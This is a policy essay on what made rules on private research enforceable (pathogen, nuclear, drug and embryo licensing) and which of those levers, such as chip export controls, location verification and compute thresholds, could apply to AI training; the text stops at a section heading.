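# What made rules on private research enforceable, and which of those levers exist for AI training

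## Why private research is hard to regulate and what makes a rule enforceable

Most rules about technology apply to products. A government sets a standard for a car or a medicine, and if the product fails, it blocks the sale or makes the manufacturer pay for the damage. Rules about research apply earlier, to the experiments, whether or not they lead to a product. Governments have imposed such rules on work with uranium, dangerous pathogens, controlled drugs and human embryos. Some policymakers now want similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI), where private companies do most of the most advanced research.

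Private research is harder for regulators to detect than sales. A seller has to advertise, ship a product and deal with customers who may complain, so regulators tend to hear about the product even if they never visit the factory. But a laboratory can run an experiment for months without telling anyone, and if the result disappoints, outsiders may never learn that the work took place.

The harm can also come before there is anything to sell. The long-standing worry about pathogen research is that scientists will make a virus more transmissible and it will then escape, so a regulator who waited for a product would act too late. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) raised a similar concern that an AI model a company uses only internally could still do serious damage, possibly more than a released one, because it may have easier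 access to the company's private code and to the files that make up the model itself.

### Public money and private laboratories

A publicly funded laboratory is much easier to regulate because the government already pays for it. Recent US policy on pathogens shows how quickly the government can act through funding, and the limits of that approach. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to pause or end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, experiments that give a pathogen harmful new properties such as easier spread. On 18 June, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, gave every institution it funds twelve days, until 30 June, to review its projects (Elliott, 2025). A White House policy in 2026 then barred federal money for seven kinds of experiment. Institutions that break it can lose their federal funding and be barred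 from new life-science grants for up to five years, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site.

A company that funds its own experiments has no federal grant to lose, so the threat of withdrawing one cannot make it follow a rule. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* that earlier policies did not cover privately funded research at all. Trump's 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, gave his science office 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal funding. The administration plans separate rules for this research, but they need an act of Congress. The rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA have the same gap, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening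 policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress should close it.

Private research is harder to regulate partly because a government needs a statute to bind a private laboratory, while a funder only has to change the terms of its grants. A statute has little effect unless someone finds out about forbidden work and the penalty is one the owner minds. For work done out of view, governments have therefore tended to look for something the laboratory must get from outside.

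### Chokepoints and gatekeepers

A chokepoint is something a researcher needs and cannot easily replace, and that a party within the state's reach can refuse to supply. A lever is a government's legal use of a chokepoint. For example, enriched uranium is a chokepoint for some nuclear research, and the licence to hold it is the lever.

The idea has a close relative in legal theory. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who did not commit a wrong, and were not its main beneficiaries, but could have prevented it. He had in mind accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. An accountant who refuses to sign false accounts can stop the fraud without any help from the police, so the law can threaten the accountant with liability for signing. Kraakman called this gatekeeper liability. He gave four conditions for using it, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History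 of Online Gatekeeping*, later applied to the Internet:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
- Private parties have too little reason of their own to step in.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

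Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, such as honest clients who face more suspicion and more paperwork.

The demand for reliability is the hardest to meet, because a gatekeeper is useful only while wrongdoers can't avoid it. For some years, Internet regulators could pressure the companies that carried or hosted unlawful material. Then newer file-sharing systems removed the central service, often leaving no company to sue or shut down. Zittrain expected regulators to turn next to the people who write the software.

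Gatekeepers also differ in how much they need to know. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report misconduct when they detect it, from bouncers, who turn away customers on simple grounds, and chaperones, who know a client well enough to monitor and influence its conduct. A uranium supplier who asks to see a licence is a bouncer and needs little expertise. Judging whether an experiment is too dangerous is closer to a chaperone's work and takes far more.

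Kraakman's gatekeepers are private parties, who may prefer to keep a paying customer, but in research the gatekeeper is often the state itself, as funder, patent office or drug regulator. The gatekeeper's cooperation is then less of a concern, and enforcement depends more on how much the researcher wants the funding, patent or approval.

Six tests follow for any proposed chokepoint:

1. Is it necessary? A researcher who can do the work without it, or with a substitute, can ignore the lever.
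2. Can someone withhold it? The owner of a machine can lock the door. Nobody can take back a published idea.
3. Can the authorities detect its use? If not, a single illicit purchase defeats the rule.
4. Are its suppliers few? A government can supervise three companies closely, but not three thousand.
5. Does it lie within the state's jurisdiction? A sole supplier abroad may be no help to a government that has no power over it.
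6. Does refusal hurt more than compliance? If obeying the rule costs more than doing without the thing, the researcher will do without.

Kraakman's reliability condition covers the tests of necessity, withholding, supply and jurisdiction, and his point about detecting misconduct at reasonable cost covers the detection test. His list does not include the test that compares refusal with compliance. His ideal gatekeeper stops wrongdoers whatever they prefer, whereas a researcher can decline a grant and continue with private money.

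Sastry and colleagues reached a similar list for AI. They argue that compute, the computing power used to develop AI, suits regulation because of four properties. It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, so a government can set a threshold and exempt smaller users. And its supply chain is concentrated in a few firms. They rated compute high on all four properties and the other inputs, data, algorithms and talent, high on none. They argue separately that compute is necessary. Their four properties don't cover jurisdiction or what a developer would lose by refusing to comply, so a government could agree with them about chips and still be unable to make a particular developer comply.

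### The five historical levers

Governments have used five main levers on research. They can require scientists to get permission to hold certain materials, such as uranium or some pathogens. Funding agencies can attach safety rules to their grants. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the agency's guidelines on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms), introduced nearly fifty years ago, with a policy on all biohazards. Drug regulators can refuse data from improperly conducted trials, which leaves the company with less evidence to support its application. Journals can reject papers, which can harm an academic's career, and patent offices can reject applications, which denies the company a monopoly. Governments can also license the building where research is done and send inspectors into it.

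### What AI developers need and what they make

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers start with weights that do nothing useful and adjust them by computation. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text or other data and learns to predict what comes next. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The whole computation is called a training run.

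Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips wired together in a data centre. Some developers own their chips, and others rent them from a cloud provider, a company that sells the use of its computers over the Internet. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a legal duty begins. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about four months.

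Which training stages count towards the total also matters. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the stages after pretraining typically need much less compute. Developers have scaled up reinforcement learning considerably since then, so counting only pretraining can miss a good part of the compute used in a run.

Running one copy of a finished model, called inference, takes perhaps a few dozen chips on the 2024 estimate, far less hardware than training takes. A developer can release a model by selling access to it while keeping the weights, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. The developer can also keep the model unreleased and use it internally, for instance in its own AI research.

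Training-stage rules apply before or during the training run, and deployment-stage rules apply when a developer releases or sells the model. Deployment-stage rules resemble ordinary product regulation, and Sastry and colleagues expect any system of AI regulation to include some. But they give two reasons why such rules are not enough for the most severe risks. First, a copy runs on little hardware and people can share or steal weights, so nobody can reliably find every copy in use. Second, a small deployment can do disproportionate harm. For example, if a model designs a dangerous pathogen, the design can spread to people who never used the model. During training, by contrast, the developer still needs a large amount of conspicuous equipment.

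Training may not always be the right place for the control. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues ask of any proposal whether compliance is possible and whether it would materially reduce the harm at a feasible cost. On AI-assisted bioweapons, they suggest that it may be better to control the laboratories able to make pathogens, or the suppliers of raw materials, if open models multiply faster than either. Their doubts about how much a chatbot helps a would-be bioterrorist were based on 2023 models and are now dated. Their argument for controlling laboratories and suppliers holds up better, because somebody still has to make the pathogen.

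### Earlier surveys of precedents, and a bias in them

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He found controllable physical assets in every case except encryption. The National Security Agency tried and failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research. The US government then treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export for two decades. Motivated users got hold of it anyway, there is some evidence that American software firms lost business, and the weakened "export-grade" versions left security holes that still caused trouble in 2023. Vermeer warns against any AI policy that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights. He adds that hardware controls may also fail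 if dangerous models become easy to build on general-purpose computers.

Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, searched more widely in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (2024). They scored US federal agencies on five measures: how many restrictions each agency's rules contain, how many of its staff hold doctorates, how heavily it has fined large companies, how often its rules mention assessing risk, and how often they mention assessing uncertainty. They dropped a sixth measure, attention to rare catastrophes, because they could not get valid results. The Environmental Protection Agency scored highest, about twice as high as the runner-up, the Federal Reserve.

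None of these measures captures what an agency can withhold, such as a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, scored in the 97th percentile for restrictions but only the 48th for enforcement. This may be because an agency that can take away a licence seldom needs large fines, or because few of the big listed companies in the sample run reactors. The data don't show which explanation is right.

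The choice of cases limits both surveys. Vermeer picked technologies partly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. Anderson-Samways and colleagues sought "extreme" cases, meaning those that scored high, and caution that a high score is not an endorsement. Choosing cases this way is sensible for finding regimes worth studying, but it gives little evidence of how often a lever works. Suppose governments tried to control ten kinds of research and succeeded with two, and both successes involved a scarce material and regular inspections. Someone who studied only the successes might conclude that the two together are enough. If four of the eight failures also had both, the combination worked in only two of six cases.

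Undetected evasion also makes rules look more effective than they were, since a laboratory that broke the rules without anyone noticing looks like one that obeyed. Even a real success may have had little to do with the lever. Dozens of countries could build or acquire nuclear weapons and, by Vermeer's count, only ten have, but he gives much of the credit to a shared view of the danger as well as to controls on material. In the 1970s, both academic and industrial laboratories kept to a voluntary pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments without any chokepoint. But that kind of agreement did not stop a Chinese scientist from announcing the first gene-edited babies in 2018, against his own country's regulations and with the knowledge of other researchers.

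## Licences to possess uranium, pathogens, drugs and embryos

The most direct way to control research is to make it a crime to hold a necessary material without a licence. Such a rule applies whoever pays for the work, so it avoids the main weakness of grant conditions. Congress adopted one for pathogens in the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, after someone posted anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001. Anyone who holds a "select agent", a pathogen or toxin on an official list, now has to register with the government. The list includes the causes of anthrax, plague and foot-and-mouth disease.

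### How the select agent rules work

Title 18 of the US Code sets a maximum of five years in prison for knowingly possessing a select agent without registration. The same maximum applies to anyone who transfers one to a person they have reasonable cause to believe is unregistered.

Older offences in the same chapter are harder to prove. Possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon can bring a life sentence, but the prosecutor has to prove that the holder intended that use. Another offence covers any type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, so the two sides can argue about how much a researcher might need. Unregistered possession is an offence even if nobody fell ill and the holder had a good motive. The prosecutor needs to prove only that the defendant knowingly had the agent, that it was on the list and that no registration or exemption covered it.

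The offence applies to private and public laboratories alike. At the end of 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program, which two US government departments run, had 230 registered institutions. Universities were the largest group at 36%, and companies made up 17%, or about forty. Even federal laboratories have to register.

To register, a laboratory gives the government a list of its agents, the rooms where it will keep them, the work it plans and the people who will have access. Inspectors visit, and the laboratory gets its certificate only if it meets the requirements. Another part of the US Code, *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, limits access to people with a legitimate need to handle the agents. The FBI checks each person for disqualifying factors, such as a serious criminal conviction. By the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The FBI found that 18 applicants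 were barred that year, and the four who appealed all lost.

Control over the material also gives the government some control over what scientists do with it. Even a registered laboratory needs separate approval for a few kinds of experiment, including some that would make an agent resistant to drugs. The programme received two such requests in 2024 and approved both. A company that went ahead without approval would risk losing its registration, which it needs for all its other work on select agents.

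Laboratories must also keep an inventory and get permission before each transfer. The programme approved 231 transfers and carried out 196 inspections in 2024. Its inspectors can arrive unannounced.

It rarely uses its strongest penalties. In 2024 it suspended or revoked no registrations and referred one institution to investigators, for failures in its inventory and records. Laboratories reported nine losses. One laboratory later recovered the missing material, and the other eight losses were record-keeping errors, such as not updating the inventory after using or destroying a sample.

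The programme takes the small number of problems as evidence that most registered laboratories comply. That may well be right, but its figures are weak evidence about undeclared material. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), one of the two agencies that run the programme, states in *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024) that the programme has received at least 100 reports since 2003 from institutions that "discovered" select agents they were not registered to hold. The authorities learned of these stocks because the holders reported them. Many of the samples had belonged to researchers who had since left. Some carried obsolete names, and some had sat unused since decades before the rules existed.

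The system also needs steady funding. In 2025, a 43-day lapse in government funding limited the work of the Federal Select Agent Program, which issued 164 final inspection reports that year (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. FBI agents arrived within hours. Butler eventually told them he had accidentally destroyed the vials. At his trial he testified that he had no clear memory of doing so, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Doctor Is Sentenced Over Bioterror Scare*.

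The jury convicted Butler on 47 of 69 counts, and the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld the result in *United States of America v. Thomas Campbell Butler, MD* (2005). Forty-four of the convictions concerned money, mostly drug-company payments he had concealed from his university. The other three concerned a package of plague samples he sent to Tanzania. He exported it illegally, broke the rules on transporting hazardous materials and made a false statement on the waybill. The jury acquitted him of nine other transport charges and of lying to the FBI. He was sentenced to two years in prison.

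None of the convictions was for possession, because the new registration rules were only just coming into force. But the case shows why enforcement relies so heavily on records. An empty space in a freezer looks the same whether someone destroyed the vial, stole it or never put it there. The jury did not convict Butler of lying about the missing vials. The charges over the package, however, could rest on documents, because he had no export permit and the waybill was wrong.

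Butler's package had done no harm. According to the sentencing transcript from the United States District Court, Butler said that the bacteria belonged to Tanzania, that he was returning them for further research and that they arrived safely. A critic of the prosecution, on a site hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, reported that the judge was lenient because Butler had no terrorist purpose and the Commerce Department would have granted him a permit if he had asked for one. These points could reduce his sentence, but he had still committed the offence.

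The case doesn't prove that pathogen rules deter violations, because so many of the convictions were about money. It may even have made scientists who followed the trial more hesitant to report gaps in their stocks, since the investigation began because Butler reported one in his own.

### The same lever in three other fields

Nuclear law relied on licences long before the select agent rules. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, the federal government owned all "special nuclear material" (roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium), and companies could hold it only with a licence. On 26 August 1964 President Johnson signed the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964), which allowed private ownership for the first time. In his *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), he called it the most significant change to atomic energy law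 in ten years. Section 20 of the act preserved the government's existing power to regulate the material. A company could now buy its own enriched uranium but still needed a licence to keep it, so the government could control who held the material without owning it.

US drug law puts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs that the government considers likely to be abused and without an accepted medical use, such as heroin and LSD. A researcher who wants to study one must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and health officials review the merits of the study. The DEA also sets yearly production quotas for manufacturers.

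In the United Kingdom, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 makes it an offence to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator, cannot license anyone to keep an embryo beyond 14 days after fertilisation or the appearance of the primitive streak (an early feature of the developing body), whichever comes first. In *The fertility sector 2024/25* (2025), the HFEA counted 19 establishments with research licences, 107 treatment clinics and 15 storage sites. Research licences need regular renewal, and a licensing panel renewed one in Coventry for three years in July 2026, according to the HFEA's *Latest decisions on clinics*.

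The HFEA inspects every clinic at least once every two years, but its only penalties are to suspend, revoke or put conditions on a licence. Prosecutors decide whether to bring criminal charges. HFEA inspectors found 131 breaches in 2024/25, but that total excludes research-only sites, so it does not measure how well embryo researchers comply.

| Material | Where researchers get it | What officials can count | Main ways round the licence |
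|---|---|---|---|
| Special nuclear material (US) | Licensed plants and reactors | Weight | Theft, or production in another country |
| Select agents (US) | Other laboratories, patients, animals and the environment | Vials, people and transfers | Natural sources, undeclared stocks and ordered DNA |
| Schedule I drugs (US) | Registered manufacturers | Weight and doses | The illegal market and new chemical variants |
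| Human embryos (UK) | Mostly fertility patients who donate them | Each embryo and its age | Work abroad and embryo-like structures grown from stem cells |

### What makes a material easy or hard to control

Possession licences are best suited to enriched uranium. Uranium ore is fairly common, but enriching it takes a large plant that needs its own licence. The material does not multiply, and inspectors can weigh it and check the weight against the records.

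Pathogens are harder to track because they reproduce. A thief can take a small amount and grow more, and the number of vials in the laboratory stays the same. A thief can also copy an AI model's weights without removing the original, whereas a stolen chip would be missing from its owner's data centre.

The 14-day limit on human embryo research is unusually easy to check. Mary Warnock, the philosopher whose committee proposed it in 1984, defended it partly on those grounds, saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records" (quoted in BioEdge, 2026, *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*). She admitted that the exact number was to some extent arbitrary. A rule against experiments on embryos that were "too developed" might have followed the moral concern more closely, but inspectors and scientists would have argued about what it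 meant.

The US statute exempts an agent in its natural environment as long as nobody has cultivated, collected or extracted it, because no government can license every sick animal. APHIS gives the example of a poultry flock that catches avian influenza. The farmer does not need to register the infected birds, but the select agent rules apply if a research facility buys birds from the same flock to expose healthy birds to the virus. The bird and the virus are the same in both cases, so officials have to consider the holder's intent, which a possession rule otherwise lets them ignore.

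Hospitals and diagnostic laboratories also find select agents unexpectedly. In 2024 the programme received 1,484 reports of agents that laboratories had identified in samples. An unregistered laboratory must then register, destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered one. Laboratories also reported 273 "releases" that year, mostly possible exposures of staff, and 190 of these reports came from institutions that were not registered, and so not licensed, to hold the agents. None of the releases caused illness.

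A possession offence covers only what is on the list. In 2017 police in Georgia found ricin, a poison from castor beans, in a man's car, and prosecutors charged him with unregistered possession. A court dismissed the case in 2018. The House Judiciary Committee's report on the *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* explains why. In 2004 Congress had tied the offence to particular sections of the health department's regulations. Three months later the department moved its main list, which included ricin, to a different section. Congress did not correct the reference until July 2019, so this offence did not cover ricin for about fourteen years.

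Updating a list can also take years when nobody has made a mistake. US law requires a review every two years, but APHIS asked for comments on one set of changes in March 2020 and didn't formally propose them until January 2024. The final rule came that December, according to Justia's record of *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service December 17, 2024* (2024). The delay mostly burdened laboratories, because the changes included removing three *Brucella* bacteria that APHIS no longer considered dangerous enough to list. In 2024, these were the three agents that laboratories most often registered with the health department's side of the programme.

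The embryo limit is in an Act of Parliament, which makes it harder still to change. In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending it to 28 days, as the Progress Educational Trust reported in *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, began a study, *Reviewing the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, and in July 2026 the HFEA (2026) expected its report that autumn. The HFEA wrote in its *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026) that the law had not kept pace with science and that legislative reform had made no progress during the year. Scientists have learned to grow embryo-like structures from stem cells, and the 1990 Act does not clearly cover these structures.

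A government can try to anticipate new science by listing a whole class of substances. In 2018 the DEA temporarily put chemical relatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, into Schedule I as a group, and Congress made the change permanent in 2025. Chemists can no longer avoid the law by slightly altering a molecule, but the class also includes compounds that nobody has tested, some of which might be useful medicines.

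**Organisms built from ordered DNA.** A laboratory that can build a virus from DNA does not need a sample from anyone else, so officials have no transfer to approve. Possession is still an offence, and the rules extend to genetic material that can produce an infectious select agent virus. In 2004 Congress set a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison for making the smallpox virus without government authority. Officials can use the transfer rules to stop a shipment before it arrives, but when someone builds a virus, they may not find out until that person already has it. This is the main argument for making DNA suppliers screen their orders.

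### The cost to legitimate research

The possession rules appear to have made pathogen research more expensive without shrinking it. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues examined publications on anthrax and Ebola in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (2010). The numbers of papers and authors grew after 2002, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in US research funding as before, and authors left the field faster than in research on an unregulated bacterium. The rules may not account for the whole increase, because the government put much new money into biodefence after the anthrax letters, and some of it probably paid for buildings and equipment that would produce few papers at first.

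Registration can also be slow. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program handled 15 applications for new registrations, 12 of them submitted in earlier years. One that it approved dated from 2019. The program does not explain the delay, which could be due to a slow regulator or, just as easily, to a laboratory still under construction. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions gave up their registrations. The three that did so in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, so the withdrawals are not good evidence that the rules drove institutions out.

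The drawbacks of licensing are clearest for Schedule I drugs, and cannabis is the best-known case. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, concluded in *The Health Effects of Cannabis and Cannabinoids* (2017) that Schedule I status impeded research on the drug. From 1968 to 2021 researchers could legally get the plant from only one grower, the University of Mississippi. A single supplier was easy for the government to supervise, but scientists had no other legal source if its cannabis did not suit their study.

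In 2011 the Food and Drug Administration cleared a trial of smoked cannabis for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder, but the researchers did not enrol their first patient until 2017. The results, published in 2021, showed that cannabis did no better than a placebo. Schedule I caused only part of the delay, because the trial also had to pass an extra federal review that applied only to cannabis, and the lead researcher lost her university post. Over the same years, several states began to license shops that sold cannabis to any adult. The federal rules held back scientists, who needed official approval and a legal supply, far more than they held back ordinary users.

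Congress has since tried to reduce these burdens. Since 2018, before listing an animal or plant pathogen, APHIS has had to consider whether the harm to research would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the pathogen off the list. The 2025 law on fentanyl-related substances also created a faster registration process for some Schedule I studies, including those with federal funding.

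## AI chips as a controlled material

Possession licences worked best for enriched uranium, which is hard to make and easy to weigh. Specialised chips are the closest equivalent among the things an AI developer needs. Two kinds of rule rely on them. Export controls restrict who may receive chips, while compute thresholds apply to the models and not to the chips themselves. New evidence in 2026 weakened the case for thresholds much more than the case for controlling hardware.

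### The supply chain

To make an advanced AI chip, a company needs a design, a factory (a "foundry") to make it, and lithography machines to print the circuit onto silicon. The finest circuits need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Very few companies can supply any of these. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs, the main type of AI chip, at over 90%. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, made most of the world's advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of EUV machines, which had taken decades and billions of dollars to develop. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods on the international nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

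Nvidia now has a large rival in Google, whose AI chips are called TPUs. Broadcom, which helps design TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Those chips had as much computing power as two million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, and twice as much as the previous quarter's shipments. A rule that applied only to Nvidia would therefore miss a great deal of hardware. But TSMC makes both companies' chips, so competition between designers has done little to spread manufacturing across more companies.

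ASML's monopoly may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had yet to produce a working chip. China also makes AI chips without EUV, though less efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. One site is a poor measure of a whole industry, but the gap suggests that a country cut off from foreign chips can replace only some of them so far.

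The three dominant companies are in three different jurisdictions, so the United States claims authority over some foreign-made chips if their manufacture relies on American technology. This gives it leverage over factories in Taiwan for as long as they need American tools. Sastry and colleagues point out that the controls also give other countries a reason to build a supply chain without any American parts.

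### How many chips a training run takes

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Its inspectors therefore know how much missing material should worry them. The equivalent number of chips depends on how large the training run is and how long it can take.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in a real training run it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. If it averages 40% of the maximum, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one chip does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take about 29,000 chips for 100 days.

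Sastry and colleagues report that a standard eight-chip machine uses 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, 29,000 chips would draw about 37 megawatts, before counting cooling and networking. A building that draws this much power is hard to hide, although an owner could put it underground or inside another industrial site, or spread the run over several places. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only a tenth as much, about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, which is far less conspicuous. A developer can also use fewer chips and train for longer. The larger run would take about 290 days on 10,000 H100s.

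On the same assumptions, the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in one quarter could carry out almost seventy runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Most of these chips will do other work, but a regulator trying to track every run of this size would still be looking for a small fraction of the world's chips.

### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Sastry and colleagues draw an analogy between AI and uranium enrichment, and are careful about its limits. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and a trained model to the enriched uranium. Nuclear regulators can control both the equipment and the product, whereas in AI only the equipment is easy to control.

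The difference between chips and uranium matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights. Many people with a bomb design have been stopped by the need to obtain uranium, but anyone with a copy of the weights doesn't have to repeat the training. Chip controls therefore have to take effect before the weights get out.

Chips also have many more uses than weapons-grade uranium, which is used mostly in weapons and some reactors. The same AI chip can train a model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. Even a single AI company uses its chips for different purposes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that, by the company's estimate, less than a third of this went on serving customers. An inspector could not learn that by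 counting the chips and would have to know what they were running.

A chip does not keep a record of its past work, so once a training run ends, the evidence is in the operator's own logs. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can check a plant's radioactive material against its accounts, and customs officers can use radiation detectors at a port. Sastry and colleagues accept that finding a data centre does not identify the models in it. The owner would have to monitor its computers and report on them, which raises problems of privacy and commercial secrecy.

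The largest difference between AI chips and controlled materials is legal. An American laboratory that keeps plague bacteria without registration commits a crime, but an American company can buy 100,000 AI chips without anyone's permission. Export controls are a poor tool for regulating the leading American developers, because they don't apply to chips that stay in the country.

A government could change this by requiring a licence to hold more than a certain number of chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry as one option. It would have to track far more items than a pathogen registry does, but this should still be manageable because developers buy in bulk from a handful of suppliers, and the registry could ignore anyone with only a few hundred chips. The technical difficulties seem smaller than the political difficulty of asking an industry to seek permission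 for equipment it already owns.

### Smuggling and proposals to locate chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the resulting smuggling as large-scale. Nobody has a precise count, but Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A developer with 140,000 H100s in one place could have carried out nearly five training runs of 10²⁶ operations each at the same time, though in practice smuggled chips go to many buyers.

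In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to an American server maker over an alleged scheme involving about $2.5 billion worth of servers. These cases show that enforcement is possible, but not what share of smuggling is caught. Export policy has also changed. On the day of the Texas announcement, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of the chips in that case, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue.

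After a chip leaves the United States, the exporter often has only the buyer's word for where it is. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows inspections of the buyer's premises, statements from the company, or "pings", signals that show roughly where a chip is.

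A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply, which includes a code that only that chip can produce. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the round trip cannot exceed the roughly 3,000 kilometres that light covers in that time. A slow reply is less informative, since the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. The method can help show that a chip is still in the approved country, but not what it is computing or for whom.

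The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America adds that the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is weaker evidence than a working demonstration would be.

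According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among the methods of checking and allows it up to a year after enactment to impose them. The bill mentions "periodic" inspections, but Rehman, who writes as an amateur, argues that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspectors can. That seems right, and US inspectors of pathogen laboratories already make unannounced visits.

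The requirement covers chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. Even if it works perfectly, it will give the US government no new information about chips in the United States.

In early December 2026 the bill was still not law, but legislators wanted to attach it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The export rules also left Chinese companies able to rent chips in other countries, a gap that a US rule began to close in November 2026.

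### What a compute threshold does

A compute threshold applies to a model regardless of where its chips came from. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer. California's 2025 law, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, as President Biden's order had done, and New York chose the same figure. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier*, a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that all three state laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

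A training compute threshold is appealing because it is simple. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for notification and closer examination. Officials would then decide on safeguards with the help of tests on the model.

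Missing a dangerous model is a much worse mistake for a filter than flagging a harmless one. The later tests may never happen for a dangerous model that is missed, while flagging a harmless model only creates some unnecessary paperwork for the developer. Recent evidence also makes misses seem more likely.

### How the threshold wears away

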